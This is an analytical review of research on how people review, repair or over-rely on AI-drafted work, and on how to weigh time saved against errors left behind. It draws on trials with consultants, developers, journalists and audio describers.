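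A regression in the paper's appendix puts the accuracy of people's judgements at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, which reverses the order in the raw data. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements, because the regression also makes flawed drafts easier to judge than error-free ones, and the raw data show the opposite. If so, the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt. But the paper gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it doesn't settle whether the prompt helped.

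Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it did not significantly improve their judgements.

Even with clearer results, accepting or rejecting a whole draft is a crude measure. Suppose one person notices that the council minutes lack a section and would quickly add it, while another would throw the minutes away. Both avoid overreliance, but the score doesn't show that only the first would have kept the sound parts. Someone who objected to a real weakness in the 651-word essay could count as underreliant because the researchers hadn't planted it. Participants didn't edit the drafts, so the experiment can't show whether those who noticed an error could have fixed it.

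The errors were also all in the plans, where people were prompted to look. A draft can follow a perfect plan and still contain a wrong figure, which people may not find by thinking about the plan's assumptions.

### Novices who edited good and poor drafts

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision people what a video shows. Each participant worked on five videos of about two minutes. They described one from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four: two poor drafts from an AI given only a minimal prompt, and two better drafts from an AI given professional guidelines and information about the video.

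Participants took about 14 minutes to edit one of the better drafts and about 30 to edit a poor one. They kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the poor ones, by a measure that combines wording, timing and delivery. Most of what they kept was sound, but the better drafts contained small errors that nearly everyone left in place.

| Problem in the draft | Draft | Editors who changed or added it |
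|---|---|---|
| Origami paper turned 45 degrees instead of 90 | Better | 1 of 13 |
| Circle drawn around the wrong part of a neuron | Better | 2 of 15 |
| Half a teaspoon of baking powder missing from a recipe | Better | 5 of 8 |
| Half a teaspoon of baking powder missing from a recipe | Poor | 1 of 6 |
| Half a tablespoon of oil missing from the same recipe | Poor | 3 of 6 |

The baking powder is the most informative case, because some people described the same video without a draft. The instruction appeared prominently on screen, and 14 of the 16 people who started from scratch included it, compared with only 6 of the 14 who started from a draft. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the drafts probably led some people to overlook an instruction they would otherwise have included. But this is a single example, which the researchers chose after seeing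 the edits.

Do and colleagues suggest that people with poor drafts recovered the instruction less often because they had so many other corrections to make. That is plausible, but the difference between 5 of 8 and 1 of 6 is weak evidence because chance alone could easily produce it.

Editors also added errors and unsupported details. The better draft of the recipe mentioned chili sauce, which the AI had taken from the video's web page. The video showed only an unidentified red sauce, and one participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup". For a clip from the film *Tangled*, another participant added an action that the draft had missed but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. The paper gives examples like these but doesn't count the errors editors introduced.

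Most deletions had little to do with correctness. Of the 719 descriptions that participants deleted, 594 (83%) repeated information in nearby descriptions, and only 19 (3%) were false.

Readers can't calculate a general repair rate from the table, because nobody listed all the errors in the drafts. The researchers found these examples by examining the results closely, and they may have noticed the most striking ones. If a professional describer had listed the errors before the experiment, the researchers could have checked whether missing the 45-degree error was typical.

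### Editing accurate and false answers

People did much better at avoiding false text in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, in which 34 employees of one company wrote answers to questions about its personnel policies. Each question came with an AI suggestion and a company document averaging 555 words. Four of the eight suggestions were accurate. The other four were hallucinations, plausible-sounding text that the document didn't support. Participants were told that the AI might be wrong and that they should check the document.

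Raters judged that participants used 91.6% of the accurate suggestions and 13.3% of the false ones. Answers were still worse when the suggestion was false, with an average quality of 4.34 out of 6, compared with 5.77 when it was accurate. Question difficulty may explain part of that gap, because each question always came with the same suggestion, and the questions the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too.

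On half the questions, participants had one of three aids: writing their own answer before seeing the AI's, reading the document first, or seeing highlights on the passages most similar to the AI's answer. None of these significantly reduced the harm from false suggestions. One participant complained that the highlights nearly always missed the passage with the answer. Highlighting text that resembles a false answer may lead readers away from the text that contradicts it.

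Having participants write an answer before seeing a suggestion showed how a false suggestion could change someone's mind. One participant first answered that they didn't have the information, then saw a false suggestion about retirement benefits and rewrote it as their own answer.

The researchers then sorted the participants into four classes and added up each person's quality scores over the eight questions.

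| Class | People | Average total quality (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliers | 9 | 43.3 |
| Under-reliers | 13 | 42.8 |
| Over-reliers | 6 | 36.0 |
| Both over- and under-reliers | 6 | 34.3 |

An over-relier was someone who used at least one false suggestion. The definition of an under-relier is less clear, and neither of two definitions matches the reported numbers. In one version, an under-relier never used an accurate suggestion. If so, only the 15 people outside the two under-relying classes used any, and they could have used at most 60 of the 136 accurate suggestions (44%), less than half the reported rate. A looser definition is someone who left at least one accurate suggestion unused. The 19 people in the under-relying classes would then have left at least 19 unused, but all participants together left only about 11.

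Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that underreliance may do less harm in writing than in decision-making. This could be right, since someone who ignores a good suggestion can still write a good answer from the document, but the reliance classes are too unreliable to support the conclusion. The over-reliers' low scores also follow partly from the definition of over-reliance, because using a false suggestion tends to make an answer inaccurate. The reported significance test compares only 34 participants' totals but uses the degrees of freedom for 272 separate answers.

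Labels like these would be crude even if they were defined consistently. A person who used one false suggestion out of four gets the same label as someone who used all four. Raters also recorded only whether an answer drew on the suggestion at all, so keeping one useful phrase and correcting the rest counted as use. Scoring each claim separately would avoid both problems.

### Tracing errors in finished work

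Another approach is to trace errors in the finished work back to their source. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five journalism students for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short TikTok videos. The students usually started from an AI-written script and said they edited about half of it. An editor reviewed the first version of every video, talked to its creator, and then decided whether the AI or the person had introduced each problem. Two professional television journalists later did the same work for four weeks.

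| | Major problems | Introduced by AI | Minor problems | Introduced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (26 videos) | 15 | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| Professionals (6 videos) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

A problem counted as major if the whole video had to be filmed again, and minor if only part of it had to be changed. The paper's breakdown by video adds up to 30 AI problems for the students, not 26. The creators had spoken these lines on camera, so they can't have skipped over them. One professional filmed a line about "training my own railings" and later explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

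Few of these problems were false claims. The most common major problem was a tone so positive that the news sounded like an advertisement. Others included scripts that were too long or had too few facts. Checking a script against the original article would reveal a missing fact, but not an unsuitable tone. The editor was on the research team and knew which scripts the AI had drafted. Because so much depended on the editor's judgement, a second person should have attributed the problems independently.

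The table shows that AI introduced most of the problems that survived editing. It doesn't show how good the journalists were at removing problems, because Wang and colleagues didn't count the ones that creators fixed before filming. To calculate the share of problems fixed, they would have had to keep each original script and have someone mark its faults.

The journalists improved with practice and feedback. Each professional's third video needed no changes, and two of the five students also reached that standard. A one-hour experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how people will edit after several weeks with an editor who points out what they miss.

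### Source links and marked passages

Users often ask for help deciding what to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a fifth of participants suggested that chatbots should consistently cite sources, and several wanted a score showing how confident the system was. Experiments only partly support either idea, and participants in most of those experiments answered questions instead of repairing a draft.

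*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's accuracy with and without source links. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, and 19.5% for those who had no links. Reading the source probably helped, but people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click. The paper also found weak evidence that people clicked less often when the AI explained its answer, so a convincing explanation may discourage checking.

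Marking uncertain passages can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer, about single tokens and about relations within the answer. People who saw the marks on relations were less likely to click source links than people in the baseline group. They were also less likely to report using links than people who saw a single rating for the whole answer. More detailed marks therefore do not necessarily lead people to check more.

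*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people repair drafts. The study gave machine translations to 42 professional editors of such texts and compared four kinds of highlighting for likely errors, including highlights made by software. Whether the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and how fast the editor worked. Human and automatic highlights differed only modestly in their effects, so making automatic highlights more accurate may not help editors much.

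As with highlighted code, the main danger is unmarked errors. Some software looks for uncertain claims by having an AI answer the same question several times and marking the parts that vary. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that this method fails when the AI confidently repeats a false claim every time. Readers may then assume that the unmarked text is safe, although nobody has checked it.

Suppose software marks six of the ten wrong claims in the 40-claim brief. The reviewer catches all six but skims the rest and catches only one of the other four. That makes seven hits, the same number as without the software. The three remaining errors are now all unmarked, so running the software again wouldn't help. An experiment on marked passages should therefore report separate hit rates for marked and unmarked errors. It should also count changes to sound claims that the software marked by mistake.

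### Why the results differ

Participants avoided most false suggestions in the study of personnel questions, but nearly all editors left the 45-degree error in the origami video. The journalists seem to fall in between. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

| Study | Reviewers | Typical error | Source available | What researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
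| Ghosh and colleagues | Online participants | Faulty step in a plan | Project material | Whole draft |
| Do and colleagues | Novices | Wrong detail or missing instruction | Video | Edits and selected errors |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Employees, about a quarter from personnel | False answer to one question | Short document | Whole answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Student and professional journalists | Unsuitable tone or awkward phrase | News article | Problems in the finished video |

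The most important difference is probably how visible the errors were. An employee had one question to answer, and a false suggestion got the main point wrong. The origami error was one number in a 355-word draft that was otherwise mostly usable. The employees also had good reason to stay alert, because half of the suggestions they received were false. People who edit a draft with few errors have less reason to expect another one, and research on rare targets suggests that they will miss a larger share of the errors.

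People in both studies had a source to check, so access alone can't explain the gap. The difference may be partly in how easy the source was to use. An employee could find the relevant sentence in a short document, while an editor had to replay the fold and judge an angle. The audio-description study doesn't report who replayed the fold, so it is unclear whether the 12 people who left the error never looked again or looked and still missed it.

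Expertise seems to help when it is relevant to the particular fault. A professional describer spotted the neuron error that 13 of 15 novices left unchanged. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The professional journalists knew how to report news but were new to role-play videos, which may be why they accepted lines that the editor found absurd. The study included only two of these journalists, so it can't show how much their experience helped.

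The results appear to conflict partly because the percentages have different denominators. The employees used 13% of the AI's false suggestions, while AI introduced 76% of the problems that remained in the students' videos. If the students' scripts originally had 200 AI-introduced problems and the students fixed 174, they would have removed 87% of them, about as good as the employees' record, but the remaining 26 would still make up 76% of all the problems in the videos.

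In the main comparisons of both experiments with prompts, none of the interventions significantly reduced overreliance compared with having none. The experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, although one paper recommends a prompt and the other found that its three aids didn't reduce the harm from false suggestions.

Studies of AI-drafted medical text show that a score for a whole draft can leave unclear why clinicians edited or rejected it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Researchers often measured the editing by edit distance or message length. These results could reflect underreliance, poor drafts or details that only the clinician knew. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted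 clinical documentation?* makes a similar criticism of scores for whole notes. The clinicians interviewed, for example, also edited notes to meet billing rules and reduce legal risk.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a more useful record, in which physicians checked 356 AI-drafted notes for hallucinations, omissions, bias and information that didn't belong, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Researchers could then check whether the physician who signed each note had corrected its errors. This would show whether physicians miss omissions more often than false statements, and whether the errors they miss are the ones that could hurt a patient.

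## Weighing time saved against errors left behind

A way of working that leaves more errors can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. To find out, researchers have to compare the whole job done with AI against the whole job done without it. *Counting the Bandages* describes two hypothetical analysts who use the same AI for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

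### Time saved, excess errors and the break-even cost

For a fair comparison, researchers randomly assign tasks to people working with or without AI. They time each worker from receiving the task to handing over the finished work, including any prompting, waiting, checking and repairing. Auditors then look for errors in both groups' final work without knowing which group produced it, because an auditor who knows that an AI wrote a report may search it harder.

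Lijo defines two results from such a study:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{E[T_{\text{with AI}}]}{E[T_{\text{without AI}}]} \qquad \delta = P(\text{residual error with AI}) - P(\text{residual error without AI})$$

$E[T]$ is the average time per task, so τ is the share of working time that AI saves. δ measures excess errors and is negative if people leave fewer errors with AI than without it.

If AI makes people faster and no more error-prone, they should use it, and if it makes them slower and no more accurate, they shouldn't. Otherwise the answer depends on what an error costs. If each residual error costs $c$ minutes later, the net saving per task is $\tau E[T_{\text{without AI}}] - \delta c$. This is zero at the break-even cost:

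$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau \, E[T_{\text{without AI}}]}{\delta} = \frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{excess errors per task}}$$

When AI saves time but adds errors, it is worth using only if the penalty for each error is below λ\*. If it takes extra time but prevents errors, the penalty must be above λ\*.

Repairing the chatbot's draft of the ordinary sales report takes 30 minutes, compared with 90 for writing it unaided, but raises the chance of an error from 5% to 6%. Repairing therefore breaks even when an error loses 60/0.01, or 6,000, minutes. Forwarding the draft unread saves all 90 minutes but raises the chance of an error by 25 percentage points, so it breaks even at 360 minutes. An error in this report loses 600 minutes, so the chatbot is worthwhile for an analyst who repairs its drafts but not for one who forwards them unread. Because τ and δ differ between these two uses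 of the same chatbot, they describe how an AI is used rather than the AI itself.

The break-even figure becomes unstable when δ is close to zero. If the true increase in errors from repair were two percentage points instead of one, the figure would fall from 6,000 minutes to 3,000. If repair reduced errors by a point, there would be no trade-off. Reliably distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 5% one would take about 8,100 reports in each group. Smaller studies should give an interval for δ and calculate the net saving under several plausible assumptions about how many minutes an error is worth. They may also need severity weights or a separate δ for critical errors, since the formula treats all errors alike.

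Researchers also have to avoid counting the time spent on the same correction twice. Time spent fixing an error before handover belongs in $T$, and time spent fixing it afterwards belongs in $c$. Lijo withdrew an earlier measure of time saved partly because it added the time spent redoing failed work to completion times that already included it.

### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

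*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured trade-off, from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make errors.

In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet of sales data looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and others had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts.

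| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time saved (τ) | n/a | 18% | 30% |
| Excess errors (δ) | n/a | 13.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Break-even cost of an error | n/a | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

Consultants with the prompting overview saved 11.5 minutes each, and 11.5 divided by 0.245 is about 47, so GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong recommendation took less than 47 minutes. Redoing the analysis without AI would take 37.7 of those minutes, so someone would have to notice the mistake almost at once, before the company invested in the wrong brand.

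The estimate is rough, but a more precise one would hardly change that conclusion. Given sampling error in δ alone, the break-even cost could range from about 33 to 83 minutes, and even 83 minutes is very little for a decision about a company's strategy.

The prompting overview may have done harm. Consultants who received it were significantly faster than those with GPT-4 alone but were correct less often, though that second difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.08). Better prompting doesn't help much if consultants don't check the AI's answer against the interview notes.

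It is less clear that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. Lijo points out that someone who knew its error rate might also have checked very little if a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. The consultants did have a little at stake, because the firm told supervisors about the top 20% of performers and denied the bottom 5% a form of recognition that affects bonuses. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told some consultants how often GPT-4 failed at such tasks, could distinguish misplaced trust from indifference.

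### Tasks where AI raised both speed and quality

The other 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, including proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to reach the last task | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
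| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

The consultants worked faster and produced better work with AI, so there is no trade-off between speed and quality to weigh. But the graders scored qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness without checking the work for errors, so δ is unknown. The size of the improvement also depends on who judges it. When people with experience in footwear design rated the creativity of the shoe ideas, the gains were 12% to 14%, compared with 30% to 34% for overall quality in the main analysis.

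Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that consultants couldn't easily tell in advance which tasks GPT-4 would handle well. Suppose nine in ten of a firm's tasks save 11.5 minutes each without adding errors, and the tenth is like the brand recommendation. Across all ten, excess errors average only 2.45 points, and the break-even cost per error is about 470 minutes. If an error costs 300 minutes, the firm gains from using AI for everything, but it would gain far more by recognising the tenth task and doing it by hand.

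Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment is an early example of the same favourable pattern. According to *Counting the Bandages*, AI cut working time by 40% and raised grades by 18%. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI it used is several generations old and grades don't measure how many false statements remain in a text.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a more recent experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. AI again raised both speed and quality, with grades also up by 18%. Grades rose by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale for ordinary tasks and by 0.27 points for agentic tasks, which require using software tools. The gain on agentic tasks could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of task.

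AI can also improve people's work while slowing them down. Lijo cites a study by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. The extra time could easily be worthwhile in medicine, but nobody can calculate a break-even cost from these results, because a reasoning score doesn't measure how many patients would have received the wrong treatment.

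### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence that AI can waste time comes from a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor.

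Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a 20% reduction. Asking people how much time they saved is therefore a poor substitute for timing them.

The trial came close to comparing work of equal quality. Developers' times included the changes they made after another developer reviewed their code, and the projects had such strict standards that accepted code rarely contained mistakes. But nobody audited the code blind, so δ is again unknown. The nearest substitute is the time developers spent on fixes after review, which Lijo calculates as 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, though that difference could be due to chance.

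The same data also support other estimates of the slowdown. Developers' average time was 34% higher with AI, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for this, Lijo finds that AI added 24% to total hours. The published 19% is an average of proportional changes, which gives a short task as much influence as a long one. This kind of average can show an increase even when total time falls. If a 10-minute task takes 15 minutes with AI and a 100-minute task takes 80, the average proportional change (a geometric mean) is an increase of about 10%, but total time falls by 14%. τ is based on total time, which is usually what an employer wants to know.

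Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other settings. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well, so an AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, a sign that early-2025 tools were unreliable on this work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The researchers consider these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

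Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% overall, but if the developer submits only the six, the trial shows no saving. METR (2026) therefore thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have affected who took part.

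Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the times being compared may not be for equally good work.

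*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how far the selection could shift the result. Giving more weight to the tasks and developers that seem to benefit most raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. The analysis deliberately leans towards high values, so 20% is not a best guess.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster, each with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, nobody had to work without AI, and the times compared are for the same quality of result. But the pilot measures one model against another,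 so it can't show how much time either saves over working unaided.

### Time saved on which tasks?

Surveys give much larger figures than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR treats even these answers with caution because developers in its first trial had overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points.

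Speed and value can differ because people choose different tasks once they have AI. In a research note, METR (May 2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and used to spend an hour on each of four documents and four pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

| Tasks compared | Without AI | With AI | Time saved (τ) |
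|---|---|---|---|
| Old workload (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 25% |
| New workload (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 33% |

The gain in value normally lies somewhere between the gains for the old and new workloads, because the engineer would not have thought the four extra pull requests worth an hour each. The time saved can far exceed the value gained. If AI takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, it saves nearly a week on that task, but the dashboard may be worth only slightly more than ten minutes' work. A study of drafts should therefore fix its list of tasks before anyone knows which ones they will do with AI, and state whether people would have done those tasks without it.

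### Why review time limits the speedup

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals compare AI-written work with work by experienced people in the same occupation. OpenAI's announcement said that AI could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure covers only the time the AI takes to produce its output. The GDPval paper also estimates what happens if an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task when the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* sets out the calculation:

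$$\text{speedup} = \frac{H}{M + R + (1 - w)H}$$

With GPT-5, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the task unaided ($H$), the AI took 4.5 minutes ($M$), review took 109 minutes ($R$) and the expert accepted 39% of drafts ($w$). If the expert does the task unaided after rejecting a draft, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times (τ of 11%). If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, the expected time is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39 times.

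Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviews them all would still spend 109 minutes on each task. GPT-5's writing time brings the total to 113.5 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert working unaided, so the speedup could never exceed about 3.6 times. An instant draft would raise that limit only to 3.7. Halving the review time, perhaps by linking each figure to its source, would raise it to about 6.8.

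The largest gap in the calculation is that it assumes the expert starts over whenever a draft fails, which leaves out accept-and-repair reliance. If the expert could repair each failed draft in 60 minutes, the expected time would fall to about 150 minutes and the speedup would be 2.7 times. The 39% figure also rests on a strict standard for acceptance, because it counts only drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work. A slightly worse draft might still be good enough to use.

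Other assumptions are too generous. The 109 minutes are the time graders took to assess the work, and someone who has to sign it might need longer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss an error. Nobody audited the work after review, so there is no δ for the GDPval speedups.

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, but that figure includes ties, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%. If experts accepted 84.9% of drafts and the times stayed the same, the speedup with one attempt would be about 2.3 times. Experts would spend most of the remaining time on review.

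A high benchmark score may not mean that an employer would accept the work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks in GDPval and similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants before they can start. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

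### Costs passed to colleagues

Time until handover doesn't include the time recipients spend on the work. Suppose an analyst saves 30 minutes by sending out an AI-drafted report with a confusing table, and three colleagues each spend 12 minutes working out what it means. The analyst's τ is positive, but the company has lost six minutes. METR's first trial likewise timed the developers who wrote the code but not the people who reviewed it.

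*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, contrasts developers' own reports with data recorded by software. In a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software teams, most respondents felt AI had made them more productive, but records collected by the company Faros AI showed that the time spent reviewing pull requests had risen steeply. By May 2026, when Faros had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

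This is better evidence of extra work for colleagues than a survey, but it doesn't show that AI use took more time than it saved. Review might have taken much less time than writing to begin with. If writing a change falls from ten hours to eight and reviewing it rises from one hour to two, review time has doubled but the total has still fallen from 11 hours to ten. The records also come from teams that chose how much to use AI, so other changes in those teams may explain part of the increase. To measure the extra work properly, researchers would have to randomise which tasks people do with AI and record the hours that reviewers and other recipients spend on the results.

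Recipients may also find AI-assisted mistakes more convincing. In the brand task, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked graders who didn't know the right answer to rate how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The average was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. Wrong recommendations also scored higher with AI, by about 1.4 to 1.8 points after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds. Nobody tested whether clients would be slower to spot these errors. If they were, each error would cost more to fix with AI than without it, and a break-even calculation that used the same cost for both would overstate the benefit of AI.

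### What an average can't reveal

In a randomised trial, people do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody sees how long the same person would have taken the other way. The table gives hypothetical times in minutes for three tasks.

| Task | Without AI | With AI, if it helps on every task | With AI, if it helps on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 90 |
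| C | 100 | 90 | 30 |

Both AI columns contain the same three times (30, 60 and 90 minutes), and the average saving in each is 10 minutes. A trial would record the same set of times in either case, so its results couldn't show whether AI had helped on all three tasks or only on task C. Lijo applied this reasoning to METR's first trial and found that AI could have shortened anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, even though it lengthened them on average.

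We also can't tell from error rates which individuals relied on AI too much. In the brand task, the share of correct recommendations fell from 84.5% to 60.0% among consultants with the prompting overview. AI may have led 24.5% of them from a right answer to a wrong one and helped nobody, or it may have misled 40% and helped 15.5% who would otherwise have been wrong.

Researchers can still estimate averages for groups of tasks or people. Lijo summarises a customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which less skilled workers resolved 30% more cases per hour with AI, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This difference is a reason to give the two groups different advice, but an overall average would not show it.

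But researchers have to choose the groups before they see the results. Suppose an AI produces an acceptable draft 80% of the time on every type of task, and a company tests it ten times on each type. By luck, about 38% of the task types will have at least nine acceptable drafts. If the company labels these types as safe to use without review, their average success rate in the test will be 93%, but 20% of later drafts for those tasks will still be unacceptable. The company could avoid this mistake by using half of the drafts to choose the task types and the other half to estimate their success rate.
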